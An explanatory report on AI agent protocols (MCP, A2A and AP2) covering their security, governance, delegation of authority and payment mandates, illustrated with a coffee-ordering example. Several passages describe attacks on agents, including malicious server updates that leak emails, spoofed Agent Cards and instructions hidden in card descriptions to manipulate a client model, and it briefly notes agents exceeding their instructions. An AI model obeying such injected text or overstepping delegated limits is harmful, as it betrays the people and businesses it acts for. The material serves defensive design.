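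The 96.6% figure covers only servers that supported dynamic registration, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers advertised. Zhou and colleagues also had to leave out 316 servers that were behind strict corporate access controls and were presumably better protected than average. The result is still worrying because ordinary users are most likely to connect to servers that accept new clients freely.

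A server can also turn malicious after its users have come to trust it. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for Postmark, an email service. It worked properly through 15 versions before its developer added a hidden change that copied users' emails to an outside address. Authorisation offers little protection in such a case, since the users had chosen to install the server and allowed it to send email. An approval prompt might not have helped either, because the request to send a message could have looked the same before and after the change. To detect the change, a deployer would have had to inspect each new version or monitor where the server was sending data.

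In April 2026 the security firm OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over who must secure the launch of local servers. A host starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file. OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can alter the file may be able to run their own software on the user's computer. One proposed remedy was for clients to launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that the unchecked command was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, and that the host's developer was responsible for safeguards. It later clarified this position in MCP's security policy.

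Anthropic's position is consistent with the rest of the design, which gives most security decisions to the host. Many programs trust their own configuration files, but the assumption is weaker for agents than for most software. As *Detecting Shadow AI* notes, many clients also read configuration files stored inside a project, so a developer who downloads someone else's project may also get that person's list of servers. Each host developer then has to notice and handle the risk separately.

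A proposal on the Model Context Protocol site would require clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the user the full command, with a warning, and get consent before running it. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already have such dialogs. The requirement would make the safeguard uniform, but it relies on people to recognise a dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected one.

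### The cost of adding security later

Bucknall and colleagues argue that such problems become harder to fix as a protocol spreads, as happened with TCP/IP, because fixes must be compatible with older systems and adopting them early brings little reward. The verified launch of local servers would have faced both obstacles. It would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a description in the new format, and the number of authors grows each month.

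Their main precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. The original, HTTP, had no encryption, so anyone between a reader and a website could read or alter the pages. In the 1990s, the browser company Netscape developed a way to encrypt the connection. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, adopted it and published a standard for HTTPS in 2000. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default.

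Encryption spread slowly mainly because the certificate a website needed to prove its identity cost money and was notoriously hard to install, and because owners of unencrypted sites suffered few direct consequences. The technology itself had little to do with the delay. Payment card rules required encryption for financial transactions, so online shops used it long before most other sites. Three changes then spread encryption to the rest of the web. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, provided certificates cheaply and simply, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required its own websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

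Bucknall and colleagues suggest equivalents for MCP: free automatic scanning of servers, development kits that warn when an agent connects to an unverified server, and large customers or government agencies that insist on verified ones. These measures would work only once the specification defines what verification involves, and it doesn't yet do so for many security features.

MCP's treatment of client registration already resembles the HTTPS story on a small scale. The maintainers began to favour a safer alternative to dynamic registration in November 2025 and formally deprecated the older method in July 2026. But they kept it available for servers that haven't switched, and their new policy gives any deprecated feature at least twelve months before removal. However, the same revision made a far larger change by removing sessions and the opening handshake from the core of the protocol,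 so the maintainers can evidently still make deep alterations less than two years after launch. Bucknall and colleagues say that they haven't shown that MCP has a security deficit, only that the conditions for one exist.

The comparison is also less exact for attacks on the agent itself. Encryption solved a well-defined problem, but nobody has a complete technical defence against text that manipulates a language model. Developers update models every few months, and each update could raise or lower this risk without any change to the protocol.

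### Who decides what the protocol contains

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies as a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation also looks after several other projects, including the Agent2Agent protocol. Anyone can contribute to MCP, but two lead maintainers have the final say over its direction. They hold the post for life and are replaced only if they leave. Six core maintainers below them decide technical matters. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these arrangements.

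The foundation has a hierarchy based on membership fees. Its charter limits platinum membership to eight companies, currently Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members share one seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the founding projects, can each veto changes to the charter or an increase in the number of platinum members. All of MCP's lead and core maintainers work for platinum members.

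The IETF fills its senior posts differently. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group. A nominating committee appoints the leaders, mostly for two-year terms. Its ten members are drawn at random from contributors who meet conditions such as having attended three of the last five meetings. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, a recall committee chosen in the same way can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote. Neither MCP nor the foundation gives its community any means of removing a leader.

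The IETF is less open in practice than these rules imply. Technology companies pay employees to take part full-time, nominally as individuals, and many key protocols came from people at a handful of firms. One analysis found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Critics also complain of a confrontational culture that puts off non-profit organisations. Random selection can't correct the companies' influence if the pool is mostly their employees, though it makes it harder for one company to choose the leaders.

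There is a reasonable case for concentrated control while MCP is growing quickly, because a small group can keep the design coherent and impose a security measure that a larger body might debate for years. In the 1980s, national standards bodies tried to agree on a complete set of networking protocols before anyone had built them. The result was so complex that TCP/IP, which already worked, displaced it. But the IETF, which has open participation, backed TCP/IP, so the episode is stronger evidence against slow formal negotiation than against open participation.

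Supporters of the present structure can also argue that dissatisfied developers are free to copy MCP and develop it separately. Bucknall and colleagues think this is unrealistic now that most of the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the foundation. They also note that only the three-year veto has an end date. They worry that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products, or refuse a security measure that those employers disliked, and nobody outside could overrule them. They don't accuse anyone of abusing their position.

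The history of HTTPS partly supports both sides. The IETF had a secure standard ready in 2000, but its open procedures did nothing to make websites adopt it. The pressure to adopt it came mostly from those who controlled widely used software or could set conditions for others. Several of MCP's platinum members both make the leading agents and steer the specification, so they could probably change the defaults faster than the web's many separate companies did. This makes concentrated control more useful for security, but it also makes it more serious that there is no way to remove the people in charge.

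A retailer has no vote in these decisions, but it can propose a change. To get a standard spending-limit field added to MCP, it would need support from one of the protocol's working groups. Agent identity and delegation are among the maintainers' priorities, but spending limits aren't, and proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers finished planning it in August, so a new field would probably have to wait for the September release. The retailer could add a running total to its own host much sooner.

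## The Agent2Agent protocol, which passes tasks between agents

The coffee supplier could offer an agent instead of a set of tools. The retailer's agent would then describe what it wants and leave the supplier's agent to work out how to provide it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines the messages for handing over such a task. Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP, took over the protocol in August. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers, reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A.

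The agent that hands over a task is the client, and the agent that takes it on is the server. An agent can be both at once, so one task can lead to further tasks at companies the first client has never dealt with.

### Finding and authenticating another agent

Under the A2A specification, every server must publish an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent in a standard format. The card must give the agent's name, version, skills, and the web addresses where it accepts requests. Each skill is described in ordinary language, so the client's model usually matches the job to an agent. The card may also name the company that runs the agent.

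A client can look for the card at a fixed address on the company's website, search a registry, or use details that a developer has entered. There is no standard registry. A retailer with a handful of regular suppliers would be safest entering the details itself, because an attacker can publish a card too. Ghumare describes two known attacks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card but changes the address, so the client sends its work to the attacker. In the other, the attacker hides instructions for the client's model in the card's descriptions.

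A company can sign its card cryptographically, and A2A recommends that clients check the signature. A valid signature shows that the card has not changed since the key holder signed it. As Ghumare notes, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

The card normally lists the kinds of credential the server accepts, such as a key or an OAuth token. The retailer gets one outside A2A, for example when it opens an account, and its agent attaches the credential to every request. The server must authenticate each request and then apply its own rules about what the client may do. The client should also check the server's web certificate.

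Setting this up between companies can take a lot of work. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity tools for agents, notes that somebody usually has to register each agent with each partner. A draft internet standard would avoid this registration by letting a client use a web address it controls as its identifier.

### How a task progresses

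A server can answer a simple message directly. For anything longer, it creates a task, gives it an ID and reports its state as the work proceeds.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task |
| Working | The agent is carrying it out |
| Input required | The agent needs more information from the client |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or someone's approval |
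| Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | The task is over and accepts no more messages |

A ninth state covers tasks whose condition is unknown. The client can check a task's state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or have the server send notifications to a web address. It can also ask for a list of its tasks. If the retailer's agent lost its connection after ordering coffee, it could avoid placing a duplicate order by checking the list first.

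The input state suits ordinary questions, such as whether the retailer would accept another brand. The authorisation state is for when an agent lacks permission for its next step. One of the specification's examples is human approval before a destructive action. The agent pauses the task and explains what it needs, and the client can then supply the authorisation, refuse, negotiate, or ask somebody else. If the client is itself working on a task for another agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request to that agent. The credential itself should go straight to the agent that needs it, because any agent that relayed it could read it.

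A2A therefore has a standard way for a request to reach a person several agents away. Kang and Diponegoro still give it no credit for escalation to humans, because it doesn't define when an agent must escalate. That seems harsh, since the mechanism exists, but they seem right that the conditions for using it are missing. The specification leaves each company to decide which actions need approval, and it lets a client resolve a request by asking another agent or a service, so the request may never reach a person.

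A2A also doesn't define an approval's scope, how long it is valid or how someone can revoke it, according to a passage AGNTCY quotes from the current draft of the specification. The company running the agent, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol has to supply those rules. Agents must not treat the pause as permission for anything, or assume that an approval covers later messages about the same task.

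### Why agents are opaque to one another

A2A's designers assumed that companies would not let outsiders inspect how their agents work. The client receives the Agent Card, the task's state, and whatever messages and results the server sends. It has no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan, and it gets information about a subcontractor only if the server's agent reports one. The server has equally little information about the client. The supplier can't tell from a message what the retailer's sales figures are, or whether a person approved the order.

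Firms have good reasons to keep their agents opaque. A supplier that exposed its agent's reasoning might reveal its profit margin or the lowest price it would accept. It would also have to tell its customers whenever it replaced a tool. With opaque agents, two companies can trade even if they use different models and software, and each can change its own system without asking the other.

Opacity also makes another company's agent hard to evaluate. The retailer can send test orders and study the replies, but the supplier could switch models the next day and leave its card unchanged. A commentary published by O'Reilly calls the resulting failures "ghost breaks", because the agent's behaviour has changed while its interface looks the same. It recommends that companies update the card's version number whenever the model changes and then review what the agent may do. A2A requires a version number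 but doesn't require companies to update it when they change the model.

### One order through three agents

Suppose the retailer needs coffee by the next morning, and its contract lets the supplier pass on the cost of delivery. The retailer's harness allows the order because the price of the coffee, $4,000, is below the $5,000 approval threshold. The retailer's agent then sends its request to the supplier's agent. The web certificate identifies the supplier's server and the credential identifies the retailer's account, but nothing identifies the manager who set the retailer's limits. The supplier's server creates a task, and both companies can log its ID.

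A2A has no field for a spending limit, so a task includes the $5,000 threshold or the $10,000 weekly budget only if the retailer's agent writes it into the message. The retailer might prefer to keep its budget private, because a supplier that knows how much a customer has left to spend has less reason to offer a discount.

The supplier has no van free, so its agent becomes a client and asks a courier's agent to deliver the coffee overnight. The courier's server creates a second task with its own ID. This time the credential identifies the supplier, and the courier knows the retailer only as a delivery address. The courier's agent quotes $1,200, which is within the supplier's spending limit for its agent, so the agent accepts. The supplier and the courier can both log the exchange. The retailer has no record of it, and the courier's server would normally refuse to show the task to a company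 that isn't its client.

The retailer's task ended with an invoice for $5,200, above the threshold for human approval. Every credential was genuine, and every agent stayed within its own company's limits. But each server checks only the agent that contacts it directly. The courier's server had good evidence that the supplier wanted the delivery, but none that the retailer had agreed to pay for it.

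Authority gets lost this way along a chain of agents. Reid and colleagues advise giving a new agent only a subset of its parent's permissions, which works within one company, where the new agent gets its permissions from its parent. It doesn't work here because the supplier's agent booked the courier with the supplier's permission, which the retailer never granted and can't narrow.

A running total in the retailer's harness would also be wrong. If the first two orders both incurred the delivery charge, the total would be $8,000 when the retailer owed $10,400. The harness would block the third order, but the retailer would already be $400 over budget. To prevent this, the harness would have to reserve the highest price each order could reach, including delivery.

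The loss of authority matters less when each company trades at its own risk. If the supplier had quoted a fixed price that included delivery, the courier's charge would have come out of the supplier's profit, and the retailer would have had no reason to care. Businesses often buy from suppliers whose subcontractors they don't know. The danger arises when an agent further along the chain can spend the first company's money, share its data or make commitments in its name.

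The supplier's agent could have prevented the surprise by moving the retailer's task to the input state and asking whether $1,200 was acceptable. A2A allows this but doesn't require it. The retailer's harness would also have had to send the question to a person, since the purchasing agent's model might have agreed on its own. An attempt to cancel the order might have come too late. The specification only requires a server to attempt a cancellation, and the supplier's agent would have had to cancel the courier's task separately.

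Reconstructing the order afterwards would require records from all three companies. The A2A specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations, but each server decides which messages to keep in a task's history. An official example extension called Traceability adds shared IDs that can link the records. According to Kang and Diponegoro, the extension doesn't make the logs tamper-evident, so in a dispute the retailer might have to take the supplier's word for what the supplier's agent had agreed with the courier.

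### Consent, authority and liability

The messages can't establish whether the retailer consented to the $1,200 delivery charge, or whether the supplier's agent had legal authority to incur it on the retailer's account. Companies and legislators have to close this legal attribution gap outside the protocol. Blycha and colleagues, who describe the gap, argue that a company's own run-time rules don't close it either, because such rules may limit what an agent can access but don't establish the legal authority under which it acts.

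Blycha and colleagues also doubt that a company could escape liability for negligence by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and published reports of agents exceeding their instructions make that easier to show. This gives deployers a strong reason to limit their agents' authority in advance, but it is less help in deciding how the retailer, the supplier and the courier should divide a loss.

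To address the problem, Darapaneni and colleagues call for an auditable chain of records from the original data to the final action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. The coffee order would need one entry for the handoff from the retailer to the supplier and another for the handoff from the supplier to the courier. The retailer takes no part in the second handoff, so it would need a contractual right to see that entry.

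Blycha and colleagues promote their own registration system, so they have an interest in presenting the gap as large. A contract could close much of it for companies that already trade with each other. The retailer and the supplier could agree on a maximum delivered price, which charges the supplier's agent may accept, and how long both must keep their logs. Contracts help less when an agent finds a new counterparty in a catalogue, because nobody has negotiated any terms.

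### Adding rules through extensions

Companies can also add rules to the messages through extensions. An A2A extension is a specification for extra data or behaviour, identified by a web address or similar label. A server lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card. The client requests extensions by naming them in the request header and puts any extra data in the message's metadata.

The retailer and the supplier could use an extension to attach a maximum total price of $5,000 to every order. If the supplier's software enforced that limit, the supplier's agent couldn't have accepted the courier's charge without asking. But A2A's guide to extensions rules out adding fields to the core data structures or values to fixed lists, so a company couldn't add a task state for "waiting for the finance manager". It would have to use an existing state and give the reason for the wait in the metadata.

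A server can ignore an optional extension it doesn't support and carry on with the task. Only the server can mark an extension as required, and it must then reject clients that don't declare support for it. In the coffee order the retailer is the client, so it can only read the supplier's card beforehand and refuse to deal with a supplier that doesn't support its spending limit, though a small shop may not have much choice of suppliers.

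Declaring support also doesn't prove that an agent obeys the extension. A supplier's software could accept the $5,000 limit as valid data and never compare it with a price. Even an honest supplier would have to pass the limit on to the courier, whose agent might not support the extension. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements*, the documentation for a commercial gateway that sits between agents, describes settings that reject requests without a given extension and others that strip extensions from messages. A company can therefore enforce its rules on incoming requests, but someone else's gateway could remove those rules from messages on the way.

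### Governance extensions since mid-2026

Kang and Diponegoro wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had proposed or implemented a governance extension for A2A. They use "governance" mainly for mechanisms that let a group of agents make decisions together, such as membership, voting and recorded dissent. Their claim is too broad if governance also includes controls on what a single agent may do, because the software security organisation OWASP proposed in 2025 to route A2A messages through a guardian agent whose responses the other agents must enforce.

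Several more proposals deal with authority or identity. An August proposal from AGNTCY addresses the lack of a field in A2A messages for naming the requested action. The supplier's software has to infer from free text whether the retailer's agent is requesting a price or placing an order, so it can't reliably enforce a rule that allows one and forbids the other. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the skill, action and resources involved. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, since otherwise a client could grant itself new ones by declaring them.

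AGNTCY also wants a standard permission tied to a single task. It would name the permitted actions, narrow with each delegation and expire when the task ended. This comes closest to fixing the loss of authority along a chain of delegations, because every server could check what the original principal had allowed. A working group is still designing the permission, and as of August nobody had registered the extension for declaring actions.

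In the same month, *A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026) proposed signed templates for agents and a verifiable record of which agent created which. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. Another experimental proposal, *Extension Manifest Convention*, would let outsiders look up the format of an extension's data, which A2A doesn't specify. Without knowing the format, a client can't check whether an unfamiliar consent extension's data is well formed.

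Some companies have adopted extensions without waiting for a common standard. The documentation for an agent platform from T-Systems, a German IT company, lists a required extension for "governed execution". The payment protocol AP2, which supports signed spending limits, also works as an A2A extension, and its documentation recommends that merchants require it. Merchants can easily do this because customers want to buy from them, and the arrangement protects a merchant's terms better than a customer's.

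As of September, no general governance extension appears to have become an official part of A2A. To become official under A2A's rules, an experimental extension needs a production-quality implementation, evidence of community interest and a commitment to maintain it. The technical steering committee then decides by majority vote, with at least half of its members present. Nobody has to use an extension even if it becomes official.

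### The case for a narrow protocol

A2A's designers deliberately left out authorisation rules. The specification treats agents like any other business software and leaves each company to decide who may do what, by user, role, project or organisation. Ghumare argues that a protocol's usefulness depends on how clearly its scope is defined, and lists a registry, the meaning of skills and payment settlement among the things that A2A leaves to others.

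Leaving approval rules out of the protocol has advantages. A hospital and a coffee wholesaler need different rules, and either may want to change them without waiting for a new version of a global standard. A protocol with fewer obligations is also easier to adopt. The OSI networking standards of the 1980s tried to settle far more in advance and lost to TCP/IP.

O'Reilly's commentary replies that A2A makes connecting systems too easy for companies that haven't written any rules. Connecting two firms' systems used to take months, which gave people time to ask who could authorise a payment. That delay disappears once agents can find each other through their cards. The commentary proposes that companies agree on a "treaty" that separates harmless requests from legally binding ones and states when a person must decide, and that they use software to enforce it. It relies on the author's experience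 with corporate teams and gives no data on how often such failures occur, but the coffee order shows how the problem could arise.

The argument for a narrow protocol is convincing for companies' policies but weaker for the format used to express them. A standard field for a maximum total price wouldn't determine how much any company spends, just as A2A's standard list of credential types doesn't determine whom a server admits. AGNTCY accepts that the boundary is deliberate, but thinks the missing permission format should be defined once and in public rather than separately in every deployment. Until then, the retailer's best protection is probably a contract clause that caps the delivered price of any order at $5,000 unless a named manager agrees to more.

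## Payment mandates and agent identity

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides a standard way to limit an agent's spending, which MCP and A2A lack. A person signs a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may buy and how much it may spend, and other companies' software checks the agent's purchases against the mandate. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The original design used three kinds of mandate, but Google reduced them to two in version 0.2, which it released when it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026.

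### Two mandates and five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and places the order. The merchant sells them, and the merchant's payment processor handles the payment. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card details and releases a means of payment for each purchase. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. It must run on ordinary code without a language model, so a model can't consent in the user's place. One company can fill several roles.

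A Checkout Mandate authorises the agent to buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate authorises it to pay for them. Either can be open, setting limits on a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, or closed, covering one specific purchase.

| Mandate | User present | User absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | User signs the closed mandate | User signs an open mandate, and the agent later signs the closed one | Merchant |
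| Payment | User signs the closed mandate | User signs an open mandate, and the agent later signs the closed one | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the goods and their prices. Both closed mandates contain a hash of this checkout, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. If an attacker tried to use a Payment Mandate for $4,000 of coffee to buy $4,000 of gift cards, the hashes wouldn't match and the payment should fail.

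Because many users don't have a digital credential they can sign with, AP2 also lets the agent provider sign for them once they have consented on the provider's trusted surface. This is simpler to set up, but merchants and credential providers must decide whether to trust each agent provider. The signature is also weaker evidence, because it shows only that the provider vouched for the user's consent.

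### Buying with the user present or absent

If the retailer's manager is at the screen, a purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier returns a signed checkout.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates. The trusted surface displays them, and the manager approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
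4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with its own checkout.
5. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

This is an approval checkpoint whose result other companies can verify. If the manager will be absent, they have to sign in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The user signs open mandates with these limits before leaving. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so only software with the matching private key can use them.

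When tickets go on sale, the agent signs the closed mandates itself and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant checks the goods against the limits in the Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider checks the amount, payee and date against the limits in the Payment Mandate. Both must use deterministic code for these checks, even if they use agents for everything else.

A company that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as violated. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly. A merchant can also ask for confirmation if it is unsure what the user wanted. Like IMDA's rule of refusing by default, this approach favours a delayed purchase over an unauthorised one.

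AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. A manipulated agent might still propose a bad purchase, but the credential provider should refuse to pay for anything outside the mandate. This is a considerable improvement on an A2A extension, because a supplier that ignored the payment limit would still need the credential provider to release the money.

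### Three coffee orders under a mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several limits. A $10,000 cap would stop the third of the three $4,000 coffee orders placed within four minutes only if the manager had chosen a cap on total spending rather than on each order.

| Limit in the Payment Mandate | Effect on the orders |
|---|---|
| Amount range of up to $10,000 | Allows all three, because it applies to each payment separately |
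| Budget of $10,000 | Blocks the third, because the total would reach $12,000 |
| Recurrence, weekly | Blocks the second and third as too soon after the first |
| Recurrence, on demand, at most two payments | Blocks the third, whatever its size |

AP2 therefore does support a cumulative limit. The budget rule allows a payment only if it keeps the total spent under the mandate at or below the maximum. But the budget doesn't reset each week. If the manager signed a one-year mandate with a budget of $520,000, the agent could spend it all in January. To limit spending to $10,000 a week, the manager would have to sign a new $10,000 mandate every Monday, or sign several at once and restrict each to payments in a different week.

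The rule requires somebody to keep a running total but doesn't specify who. The agent is a poor choice, since AP2 treats it as a potential attacker, and each supplier sees only its own sales. The credential provider is the natural choice because AP2 makes it responsible for checking a Payment Mandate's limits, along with the card network if the network takes part. The credential provider would also see all three orders if the agent placed them with three different suppliers.

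The total is reliable only if every payment goes through the same credential provider. If the mandate allowed cards from two wallets, the agent could put two orders on one card and the third on the other, and neither provider would see more than $8,000. The manager could prevent this by allowing only one card. Also, if the supplier lets the retailer pay by monthly invoice, there is no payment to check when the order goes out.

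A mandate could also have caught the courier's delivery charge in the A2A example. The supplier has to sign the checkout before the agent pays, so a price that included delivery would have appeared as $5,200, and an amount range of up to $5,000 would have blocked the payment. If the supplier had added the charge afterwards, it would have needed a second payment, which would have counted towards the budget.

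Some parts of version 0.2 don't yet fit this use well. AP2 writes payment amounts in cents, so a $4,000 order appears as 400000. It doesn't specify a unit for the budget, and its example, 1000.00, looks like dollars. If the manager's software wrote a $10,000 budget in cents and the credential provider's software read the number as dollars, the limit would become $1 million. The main specification also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Read literally, this rules out the repeated use that a budget is meant for. Recurring payments are presumably an exception, but the text doesn't make this clear.

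The Checkout Mandate is also awkward for restocking. It can list acceptable products, but it fixes their quantities, and the retailer's agent is supposed to decide how much coffee to buy. It can't spread those quantities over several orders either. The manager could instead name only the permitted suppliers, but the agent could then buy anything they sell.

Software that supports AP2 may not enforce budgets. Farigate, a small company whose gateway checks mandates, states in its documentation that it records budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them. These limits are harder to enforce than the others because the software has to keep track of earlier payments. Under AP2's rules, a credential provider that can't do this should reject the mandate. A retailer would be wise to test that with a small budget first.

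### Tokens that name the agent and its principal

AP2's mandates are a form of delegated authorisation, in which a principal gives an agent limited authority to act for it. Some agents instead use a person's own password or access token. A supplier's software then can't distinguish the agent from the person, and its log may record the agent's orders as that person's.

In OAuth token exchange, the agent's software presents evidence of the manager's authority together with its own credential. An authorisation server can then issue a delegated token that identifies both the manager and the agent acting for the manager. FusionAuth, which makes login software, has added token exchange for agents that act on behalf of users.

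Permissions should also only narrow as one agent passes them to another. AP2's method for checking a chain of mandates shows how software can enforce this. The company at the end of the chain reads every open mandate and applies every limit in it, so a later mandate can add limits but can't remove earlier ones. If the first mandate permits a set of purchases *A*₁, the second permits *A*₂ and so on, the agent can make only those purchases that all of them permit:

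permitted purchases = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

Suppose the manager allows the purchasing agent to pay any of three suppliers up to $5,000. If the purchasing agent allows a helper to pay one of them up to $2,000, the helper can do only that. If the purchasing agent sets the helper's limit at $8,000 instead, the manager's $5,000 limit still applies.

This rule limits each purchase but not necessarily the total. Several helpers could together exceed the manager's original budget unless someone counted all their payments against it. AP2 doesn't assign that job to anyone, because delegation between shopping agents is outside its current scope. The rule also wouldn't cover a courier that the supplier's agent hired on the supplier's own authority.

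### NIST's work on agent identity

A mandate shows that a particular key had permission to buy, but AP2 leaves it to other protocols to identify the agent that holds the key. NIST is working on agent identity more generally through the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February 2026. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on how agents identify and authenticate themselves.

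The same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It describes a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that these could include OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in. The project would also study logs that trace an action to the agent that took it and to the person who delegated the authority.

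Reusing existing standards makes sense because companies already run software that supports them. But MCP's maintainers have found that OAuth fits unattended agents poorly. Logs of the kind NIST describes would help the retailer find out which agent placed the third order and who had set its permissions, but they wouldn't have stopped the order.

The project seems to have produced a consultation but no finished guidance so far. In *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE describes it as a potential project and asks for views on whether it is feasible and valuable. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a 10 November conference talk on NIST's next steps.

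### The FIDO Alliance and the card companies

The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device. On 28 April 2026, it announced that two of its working groups would develop standards for agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The authentication group deals with how people delegate actions to agents and how a service can verify that an agent represents a real user. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. The payments group, which has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases that agents initiate.

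The payments group started with two contributions, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes them as complementary. AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how companies represent and verify that consent as evidence. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says the group will evaluate and further develop both, so AP2's current rules may change.

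No finished FIDO specification for agent payments appears to be available yet. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, described the main tasks as still to be done. He wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, every transaction to have a defined scope of authority, and every action to be traceable to a person who can withdraw that authority at any time. AP2 does most to meet the second requirement.

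EMVCo, the card industry body that manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let companies involved in a card payment look up what the consumer had authorised the agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

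Mandates could spread faster than other security measures have because Visa and Mastercard are involved. The card networks could require a mandate for any purchase by an agent, much as payment card rules required online shops to use encryption. Such a requirement would help businesses that pay each other by bank transfer or invoice much less.

### Six ways to trust an agent

Signed mandates are only one basis for trusting an agent. *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, by Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong, compares the trust models behind several protocols, including A2A, AP2 and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Its six categories, as listed in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), are brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. The coffee supplier could use any of them to decide whether to deal with the retailer's agent.

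- **Claim.** The supplier relies on what the agent's operator says about it.
- **Brief.** It relies on a credential from a third party, such as an auditor.
- **Proof.** It checks cryptographic evidence, such as a signature.
- **Stake.** It requires a deposit that the retailer loses if the agent breaks the terms.
- **Reputation.** It looks at feedback from the agent's earlier trading partners.
- **Constraint.** It relies on limits that restrict what the agent can do.

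A2A's Agent Card is mainly a set of claims about an agent. A signature on the card proves where the card came from, but not that the agent has the skills listed. In AP2, the signature shows who authorised a spending limit, and the limit caps the loss. Neither protocol requires a deposit or a reputation score.

AP2's combination suits payments because software can easily compare an amount with a limit. It would be less useful for an agent negotiating a retailer's supply contract, because the retailer might object to a clause that no numerical limit covers. Reputation could help there, but an agent's record may become misleading when its operator changes the model. A deposit could compensate the retailer for a bad contract, but only if it was large enough and the parties agreed that the agent was at fault.

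### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature on a mandate shows that someone with access to the key authorized the agent, but not that the manager understood the mandate. The shopping agent drafts the text, so if it has misunderstood the manager's request, the manager may see a clear and plausible description of the wrong purchase. When the user will be absent, AP2's documentation requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants. That helps, but Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many people would approve a faulty mandate anyway.

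Weekly mandates should reduce approval fatigue, because the manager makes one decision instead of approving each order, but a mistake in the mandate affects every order that week. A trusted surface could help by showing the largest possible total in plain terms, such as "this agent can spend $10,000 by Sunday", above the details.

The signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. The agent could spend its full budget on overpriced coffee and still pass every check. AP2's designers accept this, and argue only that the limits bound the worst financial result. For the retailer, that bound would be $10,000 a week, which is far better than no bound but still allows a large loss.

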